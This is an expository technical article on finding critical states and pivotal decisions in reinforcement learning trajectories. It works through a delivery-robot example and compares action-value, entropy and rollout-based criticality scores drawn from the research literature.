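# Identifying critical states and pivotal decisions in reinforcement learning trajectories

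## What it means for a decision to matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment changes, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes robots and virtual characters as having to select actions continuously over time. A single run can hold thousands of these choices, and most of them hardly affect how the run ends. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) gives the video game Pong as an example. While the ball is far away, the paddle's direction may not matter because there is time to correct a mistake, but once the ball is close, a wrong move can lose the point.

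A critical state is one in which the choice of action greatly changes the expected outcome. A pivotal decision is a choice in a particular run where a different choice would have changed how that run ended. Pivotal decisions need not be the ones agents make in critical states, as a small example shows.

### A delivery robot

A robot has to deliver a parcel. It starts at a junction, where it can go Left to a road or Right to a cliff path. The cliff path leads to a delivery with probability 0.10. On the road, the robot chooses between lane A, which leads to a delivery with probability 0.92, and lane B, which does so with probability 0.90. The reward is 1 for a delivery and 0 for a failure. The trained robot always goes Left and then takes lane B. It did so in the run that needs explaining, and the delivery failed.

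The robot faces a choice in two states, the junction and the road. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. This policy always picks the same action in a given state, though a policy may also be random and pick each action with some probability. The trajectory is the record of one run: junction, Left, reward 0, road, lane B, reward 0. Such a task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

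The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the run. Many tasks discount later rewards, so that the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach counts for only 0.86. The robot's task has no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so each run has a return of either 1 or 0.

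A return belongs to one run, whereas a value is an expectation, the average return over all the runs that might follow. Three such quantities recur throughout the subject, and Murphy defines them for a given policy $\pi$ as follows:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0 \mid s_0 = s]$$

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0 \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a]$$

$$\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

The state value $V$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows the policy. The action value $Q$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$, whatever the policy would have picked, and then follows the policy. The advantage is $Q - V$, the expected gain or loss from taking $a$ once. Under the robot's policy, the junction has a state value of 0.90. The run in question had a return of 0, which is consistent with that value because one run in ten ends that way.

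### The agent's own policy and the best policy

Every action value rests on an assumption about what the agent does afterwards. $Q_\pi$ assumes that it carries on with its own policy, faults included. The other common choice, $Q^*$, assumes that it acts as well as possible from the next step on:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ ranges over the actions available there. The equation for $Q_\pi$ replaces the maximum with an average over the policy's actions. After going Left, the robot will take lane B under its own policy and deliver with probability 0.90, so $Q_\pi(\text{junction}, \text{Left}) = 0.90$. Under the best policy it would take lane A, so $Q^*(\text{junction}, \text{Left}) = 0.92$.

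| State and action | Q, own policy | Advantage, own policy | Q, best policy | Advantage, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, Left | 0.90 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Junction, Right | 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.10 | −0.82 |
| Road, lane A | 0.92 | +0.02 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Road, lane B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.02 |

Lane B is a mistake, but its advantage under the robot's own policy is zero. The advantages in a state, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, average to zero, so an action that the policy takes every time must have an advantage of zero. An analyst who looks only at the own-policy advantages of the actions taken will therefore never find a mistake that a fixed policy makes every time. The mistake shows up only in a comparison with the alternatives, either as lane A's advantage of +0.02 under the robot's policy or as lane B's advantage of −0.02 under the best policy.

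The two sets of numbers are close in this example, but they can be far apart. Suppose the road had a third lane that delivered only one time in ten, and a badly trained policy always took it. Left and Right would both be worth 0.10 under that policy, so the choice at the junction would make no difference. Under the best policy, the same choice would still be worth 0.82. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly point out that a chance at a three-point shot in basketball is less critical for a novice, who will probably miss, than for a professional.

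Papers are not always clear about which version they use. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) labels its action value with the robot's policy, $Q^\pi$, but its formula takes the maximum over later actions, which makes it the value under the best policy.

Discounting can also determine whether a choice matters. Murphy describes a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 for leaving at the bottom. In the middle square, without discounting, a step up and a step down are both worth 1, because an agent that goes the wrong way can turn around and still collect the full reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the step down is worth 0.9 and the step up about 0.73, only because stepping up delays the reward by two steps.

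### Three questions about one choice

Asking whether a decision mattered can mean asking how much a choice in that state could matter, how much worse the chosen action was than the best one, or whether the choice caused the outcome.

How much a choice could matter is a property of the state, regardless of what the agent went on to do there. Spielberg and Azaria define a state's criticality in this sense, as the variability of the expected return across the available actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the robot's own policy, the expected returns of the better and worse actions differ by 0.80 at the junction and by 0.02 on the road. There are several ways to turn these gaps into a score, but with only two actions in each state, any sensible one will rank the junction far above the road.

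The shortfall from the best choice is a property of an action. Left was the best action at the junction, so its shortfall was zero, while lane B had a shortfall of 0.02. In the failed run, the robot therefore got an important choice right and a nearly trivial one wrong. Ranking states by criticality puts the junction first, even though the robot chose correctly there.

An action can also be the best available and still contribute nothing. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a small task in which the first action alone determines the return. Every later action is optimal because all the alternatives do equally well, so none of them helps bring about the reward. The survey is about credit assignment, the problem of determining how much past actions contributed to a later result. According to the survey, researchers often measure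 credit by the advantage or the action gap, although the field has no agreed formal definition of credit.

Whether a choice caused an outcome depends on what happened in a particular run, which the table doesn't show. Under the simplest test, the but-for test, a choice caused a failure if the failure would not have happened had the robot chosen differently. If a deep pothole in lane B stopped the robot and lane A was clear, the choice of lane was pivotal, even though its expected loss was only 0.02. The same choice, with the same values, would have made no difference if a fallen tree had blocked both lanes. Going Left could also be a but-for cause of failure, despite being by far the better bet, if the cliff path happened to be passable that day and going Right would have delivered the parcel.

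*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) explains that a decision process alone cannot determine which state would have followed an alternative action in a particular run. The process gives only the probabilities of the next state, so identifying that state requires a model that also holds fixed the randomness in that run. The but-for test, which counts a decision as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it, also has known faults, and formal definitions of an actual cause exist largely to repair them.

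People seem to keep the forward-looking and backward-looking questions apart when they judge one another. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) distinguishes criticality, which is how important a team member seems for the result before anyone has acted, from pivotality, which is whether that member's performance made a difference to the result or how close it came to doing so. When 40 participants rated players' responsibility in team games, the average rating rose from 48 to 82 when a player became pivotal and criticality stayed constant, and from 25 to 66 in a comparison where criticality rose and pivotality stayed constant. A model that combined the two fitted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.90. A follow-up, *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023), found that when people judge how critical a player is,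 they consider the player's chances of being pivotal for a win and disregard the losses. The parallel with reinforcement learning is loose, since these studies concern the criticality of a person and the robot's case concerns the criticality of a state.

### Who needs the answer

A person debugging a failure starts with a bad outcome and a long record. Grushin and colleagues give the example of an analyst who must explain why a shipment arrived 20 hours late after a series of detours, using a record that may contain thousands or even millions of steps. A criticality score can direct the analyst to the few steps with the most at stake, but it is a poor guide to what should be changed. In the robot example, the score singles out the junction, where any change would make the outcome much worse. The useful change is to take lane A, which reduces failures from 10% to 8%.

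*Who Broke the System?* (2026) studies failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together. It looks for the earliest step at which replacing the action with an ideal one, then simulating the rest of the run again, turns failure into success. This rule requires a known failure, so it can't be applied until the run is over.

A person deciding when to watch an agent has to decide before the outcome is known. Grushin and colleagues describe a team that oversees several drones or self-driving trucks and cannot watch them all at once. They define the safety margin as the number of random actions an agent could take before the expected loss passes a set tolerance. For an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of losses fell within the smallest 5% of margins. This suggests that watching the one decision in twenty with the smallest margin could prevent up to about half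 the losses, if the person watching knows the right move.

A supervisor needs to know more than the stakes, because an agent may handle a critical state perfectly well. The robot never goes wrong at the junction, so a person supervising it there would have nothing to correct. Huang and colleagues want users to take control only where a choice is critical and the policy is likely to get it wrong, and they tried to teach this by showing people how a policy acts in its critical states. In their Pong study, almost half of the participants who had seen the policy act correctly in such states still chose to take over in a similar one. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends human attention before an irreversible contact, where the stakes are high, but also in states on which the policy has not been trained and where signals about the outcome disagree. The last two conditions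 concern how far anyone can trust the agent or the evidence, which the spread of action values does not measure.

Assigning responsibility for an outcome requires analyzing the particular run that produced it. Triantafyllou and colleagues treat this after-the-fact analysis as central to accountability. It identifies the actions that caused the outcome and then how responsible each agent is for it. The answer depends on the standard. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) holds an agent responsible for an outcome only if the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter how the others acted. If chance takes the place of the other agents, the robot is not responsible under this standard, because even lane A fails eight times in a hundred. Under the but-for test, the robot's choice of lane B is still a cause of the failure if lane A happened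 to be clear.

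## Scoring a state by the spread of its action values

An analyst who has an agent's action values can look for critical states without running the agent again, by checking how much the values differ within each state. Researchers have measured this spread in several ways, which can rank states differently when there are more than two actions.

### Best minus worst

One score subtracts the lowest action value in a state from the highest:

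$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Clouse introduced $I(s)$ in 1996 as a rough measure of a learner's confidence. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) used it to measure how much a state matters. In its experiments, a trained teacher agent watched a student agent learn the same task and could recommend an action only a fixed number of times. The teacher saved its advice for states where $I(s)$ reached a threshold. In the video game Pac-Man, it could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. When teacher and student used the same learning algorithm and the same description of the game, saving advice for important states worked slightly but consistently better than giving it all at the start. Students did better still when they announced their next move and the teacher gave advice only if the state was important and the move was wrong.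 Without checking the move, the teacher can waste advice on important states that the student already handles well.

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used the same formula to choose video clips that show people how an agent behaves. The algorithm ran 50 games of Pac-Man, picked five high-scoring states and showed 40 steps of play around each. Forty participants watched clips of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf. Participants' odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with these clips as with random ones, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. High-scoring states often resemble one another, so the paper also tested a version that avoided near-duplicates. In a second experiment, with 48 participants, this version helped people tell apart the two agents closest in skill.

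*Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) points out that subtracting the worst action value from the best pessimistically assumes that the student will take the worst action available. Amir and Amir similarly acknowledge that when there are many actions, an agent may never consider the worst one.

### Best minus average, and variance

Huang and colleagues compare the best action with the average action instead:

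$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The result is the expected loss from picking one action at random instead of the best one.

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, start from uncertainty about the return. In a critical state, they reason, much of that uncertainty disappears once the agent has picked an action. They therefore define the importance of a state as the variance of the return $G$ before the choice, minus the average variance that remains after it:

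$$\mathrm{SI}(s) = \mathrm{Var}[G \mid s] - \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}[G \mid s,a]\big]$$

The total variance has two parts, the variance between actions and the average variance within each action:

$$\mathrm{Var}[G \mid s] = \mathrm{Var}_a\big[\mathbb{E}[G \mid s,a]\big] + \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}[G \mid s,a]\big]$$

Subtracting the second part leaves only the first. Since $\mathbb{E}[G \mid s,a]$ is the action value, the score is simply the variance of the action values:

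$$\mathrm{SI}(s) = \mathrm{Var}_a\big[Q_\pi(s,a)\big]$$

Karino and colleagues give every action in the current state the same probability and let the policy choose actions after that. This avoids estimating the whole distribution of returns.

If the delivery robot chose at random at the junction and then followed its policy, it would deliver half the time, and the return would have a variance of 0.25. The chance of delivery is 0.90 after going Left and 0.10 after going Right, so the remaining variance is 0.09 in both cases. The choice therefore accounts for 0.16 of the variance. On the road, the variance is 0.0819 before the robot picks a lane and 0.0818 on average afterwards, so almost all of the uncertainty there is due to chance.

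The other two scores are best minus worst, which is 0.80 at the junction and 0.02 on the road, and best minus average, which is 0.40 at the junction and 0.01 on the road. When a state has two actions whose values differ by $g$, best minus worst is $g$, best minus average is $g/2$ and variance is $g^2/4$, so the three scores always rank such states in the same order. But the junction scores 40 times as high as the road on the first two measures and 1,600 times as high on variance, because variance squares the differences.

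Spielberg and Azaria divide the variance in a state by the largest variance the agent has met so far, to get a score between 0 and 1. The junction then scores 1 and the road about 0.0006. The score is relative, so if the robot later reached a state with a variance of 0.64, the junction's score would drop to 0.25.

### How the choice of comparison changes the ranking

Suppose the robot has ten possible moves in a yard. Nine lead to a delivery with probability 0.90, and the tenth takes it into a ditch, where it always fails. A second yard has three moves that end in a ditch, and a narrow bridge has nine. The table compares these places with the junction and the road. Its last column gives the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random the robot's choices are, assuming that in the three new places it is equally likely to pick each safe move.

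| State | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Variance | Policy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Road | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Yard, one fatal move in ten | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.073 | 2.20 |
| Yard, three fatal moves in ten | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.170 | 1.95 |
| Bridge, nine fatal moves in ten | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.073 | 0 |

Best minus worst ranks the first yard above the junction because of a single absurd move. A random choice loses only 0.09 in value on average in that yard, against 0.40 at the junction. Best minus worst also gives the yard and the bridge the same score, although almost any move is safe in the yard and almost none is safe on the bridge.

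Variance doesn't separate those two places either. It measures how far the values lie from their average, so one bad move among nine good ones counts the same as one good move among nine bad ones. Variance even ranks the bridge below the junction, though a random move on the bridge loses twice as much value. Best minus average gets this comparison right, but it would be a poor guide to the risk of sabotage, since a saboteur would pick the ditch on purpose. The right score depends on what might make the agent depart from its best action.

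Spielberg and Azaria raise the opposite worry. On a straight, empty road, most small changes of speed or steering are harmless, so the variance may be low even though a sharp turn would put the car into a wall. They suggest weighting the expected returns by the probability that the policy takes each action, but they did not test the idea, and their wording allows two readings. If the probabilities serve as weights in an ordinary variance, a policy that never makes the sharp turn gives it no weight, and every state scores zero under a deterministic policy like the robot's. If instead each value is multiplied by its probability before the variance is taken, the robot's products are 0.90 and 0 both at the junction and on the road, and both states score 0.2025. Under either reading, the robot's important choice gets the same score as its trivial one.

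### Reading criticality from the policy

Some agents learn a policy without learning action values. For these, researchers look at how strongly the policy prefers some actions to others. One measure of this is entropy:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when it takes all actions equally often. Huang and colleagues propose calling a state critical when its entropy falls below a threshold. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) uses negative entropy as one of six criteria for deciding where an alternative run should branch from the original.

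Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, score a state by subtracting the probability of the agent's least likely action from that of its most likely one. They use this score to time attacks that slightly alter the images the agent sees to push it toward its least preferred action. Across five Atari games, attacking only when the score passed a threshold cut the agent's reward as much as attacking at every step, with about a quarter as many attacks. Comparing with the worst action makes sense here because the attacker is trying to make the agent take it.

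For agents that learn action values, Lin and colleagues first convert the values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/T}$. Lowering the temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more sensitive to differences in value. At $T = 1$, the robot's junction scores 0.38 and the road 0.01. At $T = 0.01$, the junction scores 1.00 and the road 0.76, even though the road's actions differ by only two percentage points in delivery rate. Users of this version therefore have to choose the temperature as carefully as the threshold.

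All these policy-based scores assume that an agent has strong preferences only where its choice matters, but ordinary training doesn't encourage this. The robot always goes Left and always takes lane B, so its entropy is zero and its probability gap is 1 in both states. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with a method that rewards randomness as well as success, which encourages an agent to act randomly where little is at stake and consistently where a lot is. *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) likewise warns that, without a reward for randomness, agents that choose climate policies in a simulation may become almost deterministic, making nearly every state look critical. Its score is best minus average, applied to the policy network's raw outputs before these become probabilities.

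Even with such training, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable than entropy. A policy can earn the bonus for randomness by exploiting quirks of its environment, such as a simulator that clips actions outside the permitted range. Different choices beyond the limit then have the same effect, so the policy can have high entropy without losing reward.

Entropy can also be high in a critical state if many of its actions are safe, as in the second yard. The seven safe moves there give the policy an entropy of 1.95, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten actions, although the other three moves are fatal. A state with two equally good actions has an entropy of at most 0.69, so it looks more critical than the yard even though the choice of action doesn't matter. Dividing each entropy by the maximum for its number of actions corrects the order, giving 0.85 for the yard and 1 for the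 harmless state. But 0.85 is still high, so a rule that selects low values would probably miss the yard.

### Values, thresholds and continuous actions

The spread of a state's action values is only as reliable as the values themselves. Torrey and Taylor used the fully trained teacher's values, because a student's partly learned values reflect its confidence more than the task. Amir and Amir used each agent's own values and warn that a weak agent may not recognize the states that people would consider important. In their first experiment, participants' preference for the importance-based clips was statistically significant only for the best-trained agent, possibly because the weaker agents' values were inaccurate. Accurate values can also mislead if they assume a bad policy later on. For example, a robot that always takes a terrible lane after a junction gains nothing by choosing well at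 the junction.

Turning a score into a list of critical states requires a cutoff. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the one that worked best, which requires a result to tune against. Karino and colleagues took the top 10% of states and found that varying this share between 5% and 50% made no significant difference in their larger tasks. A percentage is easy to reuse in a new task, but it selects states even in a task where no choice matters. A fixed threshold can select none, but it depends on the units of reward. If a delivery were worth 100 points instead of 1, the gap between the best and worst action values at the junction would rise from 0.80 to 80, and the variance from 0.16 to 1,600. Rudd-Jones and colleagues call any threshold arbitrary and prefer to plot the score over whole trajectories.

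The formulas also require a finite list of actions, but a steering wheel can turn by any amount. Huang and colleagues divided the steering range into 200 possible actions. For a simulated two-legged walker, Karino and colleagues drew 1,000 random actions in each state and took the variance of their values. Sampling works better for variance than for the difference between the best and worst values, because the estimated variance stabilizes as the sample grows, while the lowest value found can keep falling.

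*DiVeR* (2026) scores states without action values. It works with robot policies built on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It samples several candidate movements from the policy and measures how much they differ in the model's internal representation. The candidates stay close together while the robot moves through free space and spread out just before it grasps an object. This spread correlates with a measure of criticality based on simulated continuations.

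In that work, disagreement among likely actions is a sign that a state is critical, whereas Huang and colleagues look for agreement. *CARL* (2025) likewise reports higher entropy in the critical states of language-model agents. The difference probably comes from training. A policy rewarded for randomness spreads its choices where doing so is harmless, while a policy without that bonus may spread them where it is unsure what to do. Anyone using entropy as a score therefore needs to check whether high or low entropy marks critical states for their agent.

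### Early tests of the scores

Huang and colleagues tested whether seeing critical states helps people judge a policy. In their first study, most of the 72 participants saw a hand-picked set of states from Pong with at most one error, while a comparison group learned only how often the policy won. Seeing a wrong action in a critical state sharply lowered people's trust. Leaving out a critical state, or including one that wasn't critical, had no significant effect on their ratings. People who rely on such a list may therefore not notice when the score has missed a critical state.

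The second study had 60 participants and used two real trained policies that steered a simulated car along a highway. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once in 700 steps, while the other had trained for 3,000 and crashed about once in 640. The researchers ran each policy for 10,000 steps, sorted the most critical 10% of states into ten clusters of similar states and showed some participants the top state from each cluster. A second group saw a one-minute drive instead, and a third saw randomly chosen states. Participants who saw the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. They also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but that difference was not statistically significant. The difference in willingness to take control did not appear in the other two groups.

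Karino and colleagues used their score to speed up learning. A learning agent has to balance exploring, often by acting at random, against taking the action that currently looks best. Their agent took the best-looking action 95% of the time in critical states and explored more elsewhere, which kept the total amount of exploration about the same. In a maze of 121 squares with a single gap between cliffs, the gap had the highest score. The median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450 over 100 runs with each method. The agents also received more reward than agents using standard exploration during the last 97.5% of training on the Atari game Breakout and the last 63% on the two-legged walker. They note that the method brings no benefit in tasks without critical states.

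Spielberg and Azaria had less success with a variance score. Their learning algorithm updates an action's value from the estimated value of a later state, which it chooses by looking ahead until the criticalities of the states along the way add up to 1. In Pong, with a hand-written criticality function based on the ball's distance, the agent drew level with the computer opponent after about 3,500 games, roughly twice as fast as a standard deep Q-learning agent. When the agent calculated criticality from the variance of its own action values, it did only slightly better than one that always waited for the full return.

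The learned score ranked states with an approaching ball above those with a receding one, but the difference was smaller than in the handwritten function. That may explain why variance worked better for Karino and colleagues. Their method depends only on which states rank highest, whereas Spielberg and Azaria's adds the scores together and so also depends on their size. Ranking states correctly is easier than estimating how much reward is at stake, and replaying choices is the only direct way to test such an estimate.

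### How criticality changes during training

Action values change as an agent learns, so the scores do too. In some runs with the two-legged walker, Karino and colleagues saw the return climb quickly soon after the agent began to identify the states that ended up as its ten most critical. They did not see this pattern in other runs.

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can also lose this knowledge. They tracked the variance of action values while agents learned a version of the cliff maze with continuous positions. Five agents reduced their exploration on a fixed schedule, and five others reduced it only when their average reward improved. Both groups reached similar rewards. In the first group, the gap between the cliffs appeared critical early in training, but its criticality later faded.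 The second group seemed to retain it.

The same thing happened in a highway driving simulator, where the researchers measured criticality in four dangerous situations they had set up by hand. Under the fixed schedule, the scores rose for about 1,000 episodes and then fell in all four situations, even as driving performance kept improving. Under the adaptive schedule, the scores fell in only one of the four.

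The cliffs were as dangerous at the end of training as at the beginning, so a fading score at the gap must reflect a change in the agent's estimates. A plausible cause is that once the agent stops making fatal moves, it gets no more data about them, and its estimates of their value drift. The agent can still perform well because it only needs to rank the best action highest. But an analyst who calculates scores from the finished agent could miss the most dangerous place in the maze.

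It is less clear why the adaptive schedule helped. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues credit more varied experience in critical states. Yet both groups passed through the gap about equally often, roughly 6,000 times per agent, and the agents on the fixed schedule spread their choices more evenly there, including fatal moves. The researchers also caution that a high variance may reflect the network's uncertainty about its values, so a rising score does not always mean that the agent has learned how much its choice matters.

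### Adding progress toward the goal

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, extend best minus worst from single states to whole trajectories. They multiply the gap in each state by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, then average over the run:

$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}\Big(\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \min_{a'} Q(s,a')\Big)\left|\frac{V(s)}{V(s_{\text{goal}})}\right|$$

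Here $|\tau|$ is the number of steps in the run. The researchers wanted to find the best runs among good and bad ones collected throughout training. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, the five runs that ranked highest on the plain gap had an average reward of 117, and all lasted until the 1,000-step time limit. With the goal term, the top five had an average reward of 207 and an average length of 319 steps. Replacing the goal term with the policy's entropy gave an average reward of only 121. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, the goal term shortened the average run only from 70.0 steps to 68.8.

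Clifford and colleagues then forced a different action at each step of the top run in turn. When the goal term was included in choosing the run, every alternative in Acrobot took longer than the original. Some alternatives to the run chosen by the plain gap were shorter, so that run was not the best available. The method is less useful for a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all equally good. For these agents, the researchers suggest looking for the few critical states within a single run.

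The robot example shows that a high score does not guarantee a good run. The robot's policy gives both the junction and the road a value of 0.90. If the goal has a value of 1, the junction contributes 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 and the road 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018. A run that goes Left and takes lane B therefore averages 0.369, whether or not the parcel arrives. A run that goes Right passes through only one state with a choice, the junction, and scores 0.72. The formula gives the cliff path the higher score because it ignores which action the robot took and because the unimportant choice on the road lowers the other run's average.

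The goal term can also hide an agent's worst mistakes. If a policy always makes a fatal move in a state where a safe one is available, the value of that state under the policy is 0. Multiplying by 0 removes the state from the ranking, however much the two moves differ in value.

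## Replaying a choice to measure its effect

With a simulator, an analyst can measure how much a choice matters without relying on the agent's own estimates. The analyst restores the state in which the agent made the choice, forces a different action, lets the policy continue and records the return. Chance affects the return of each simulated continuation, or rollout, so the analyst runs many and compares their average return with the average for the agent's own action. For example, the delivery robot will deliver about 100 parcels in 1,000 rollouts that start by going Right at the junction, and about 900 in 1,000 that start by going Left.

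Forcing a particular action estimates that action's value. To get a single number for the state, the analyst must also decide what replaces the agent's choice.

### True criticality

Grushin and colleagues put random actions in its place. They define the true criticality of step $t$ as the return the agent can expect to lose if it acts at random for $n$ steps and then goes back to its policy:

$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma]$$

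Here $R_\gamma$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onward. The policy $\pi'(t,n)$ picks uniformly among all available actions, including the one $\pi$ would have chosen, at steps $t$ to $t+n-1$, and is otherwise identical to $\pi$. True criticality is measured in units of reward, so a value of 0.40 for the robot means 40 fewer deliveries per hundred runs.

| Starting point | Random steps | Expected return, own policy | Expected return, random steps first | True criticality |
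|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Junction | 2 | 0.90 | 0.505 | 0.395 |
| Road | 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | −0.01 |

One random step at the junction sends the robot Left half the time, for an average of 0.50. A second random step makes the loss slightly smaller, because the robot usually takes the worse lane and a random step sometimes puts it in the better one. On the road, acting at random is better than following the policy, so the true criticality is negative.

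Grushin and colleagues rejected two other definitions. One replaces the agent's action with the one its policy ranks lowest, which can miss a critical state because that action may be harmless. The other uses the variance of the return, which can be lower where a random action does more harm, as with the bridge and the junction.

### When the agent's own choice is the mistake

For a single random step, true criticality is the value of the state minus the average action value, and this difference has two parts:

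$$c(t,1;\pi) = \Big(\max_a Q_\pi(s_t,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q_\pi(s_t,a)\Big) - \Big(\max_a Q_\pi(s_t,a) - V_\pi(s_t)\Big)$$

The first part is the best-minus-average score, and the second is how far the policy falls short of the best action. At the junction the robot takes the best action, so both measures equal 0.40. On the road the score is 0.01 and the shortfall is 0.02, so the difference is −0.01.

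The badly trained policy always takes a third lane, where the robot delivers one time in ten. If it chose a lane at random, it would deliver with probability 0.64, so the true criticality of the road is 0.10 − 0.64 = −0.54. A list sorted by true criticality would therefore put this road at the bottom, even though it is where the robot most needs help. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality is low when an agent's own actions lead to its destruction.

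Measuring the loss against the best possible policy would avoid this. The three-lane road would then score 0.92 − 0.64 = 0.28. But the analyst would first have to find a near-optimal policy, which may be harder than the original problem. Grushin and colleagues reject the idea for that reason.

A clearly negative value identifies a place where random behavior beats the agent. A value near zero can mean either that the choice doesn't matter or that it matters a lot and the agent picked an action of average quality. When $n = 1$, an analyst can tell these two cases apart without running more rollouts by recording which random action each rollout used and averaging the returns for each action separately.

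### How many rollouts an estimate needs

An exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of random actions. With six actions and 16 random steps, there are about 2.8 trillion sequences. Grushin and colleagues therefore take a sample:

1. Run the episode under the policy up to step $t$ and save the state.
2. Continue under the policy for $h$ more steps and add up the discounted rewards.
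3. Reload the state, take $n$ random actions, follow the policy until $h$ steps have passed, and add up the discounted rewards. Do this $N$ times and average the totals.
4. Subtract this average from the total in step 2.

The recipe assumes that the environment is deterministic (the same actions always lead to the same states) and that the simulator can save and reload a state. If the environment is random, the analyst has to repeat step 2 as well. If a deterministic simulator can only start from the beginning, the analyst can replay the recorded actions up to step $t$, which takes longer. The method fails if the environment is random and the simulator cannot reload.

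Stopping after $h$ steps cuts off part of the effect. If the change in reward is on average the same at every step, the missing share is $\gamma^h$. Keeping it to a chosen level $\epsilon$ requires

$$h = \lceil \log_\gamma \epsilon \rceil$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this horizon is 459 steps, and with $\gamma = 0.999$ it is 4,603. The assumption of a steady effect is strong. If a mistake first lowers the reward 500 steps later, a horizon of 459 misses the whole effect, although discounting would have shrunk that loss to less than 1% of its undiscounted size.

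Sampling adds a second error. If the measured losses have a standard deviation of $s$ and roughly follow a normal distribution, then

$$|\text{sampling error}| \le \frac{t_\alpha\, s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $t_\alpha$ is a constant that depends on the confidence level and is about 2 for 95%. Grushin and colleagues check this bound after every rollout and stop when it falls to 0.2, after a minimum of ten rollouts. For losses with a standard deviation of 0.5, that takes 27 rollouts. Together with the run under the agent's own policy, this makes 28 runs of 459 steps, or 12,852 simulated steps, for one value of $n$ in one state. Halving the error to 0.1 takes 99 rollouts.

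The robot's runs are short, but their outcomes depend on chance, so each random rollout must be paired with one that follows the policy. At the junction, 36 pairs reduce the error to 0.2. On the road, the effect is only 0.01, and reducing the error to that size takes about 6,600 pairs.

The stopping rule can end sampling too early when disasters are rare. In a deterministic game where nine moves out of ten are harmless and the tenth loses ten points, the true criticality is 1 point, but there is a 35% chance that ten random rollouts all miss the bad move. Every measured loss is then zero, so the standard deviation is also zero, and the program stops with an estimate of zero. A 95% chance of trying the bad move at least once requires 29 rollouts.

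Using the same random events for both rollouts in a pair, a technique called common random numbers, can greatly reduce the number of pairs needed. Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 decides each of the robot's runs, so that the robot delivers in lane B if the number is below 0.90 and in lane A if it is below 0.92. With the same number, the two lanes give different results only 2% of the time. The random pick is lane A in half of the pairs, so only 1% of pairs show any difference, and about 380 pairs are as accurate as 6,600 with separate random numbers.

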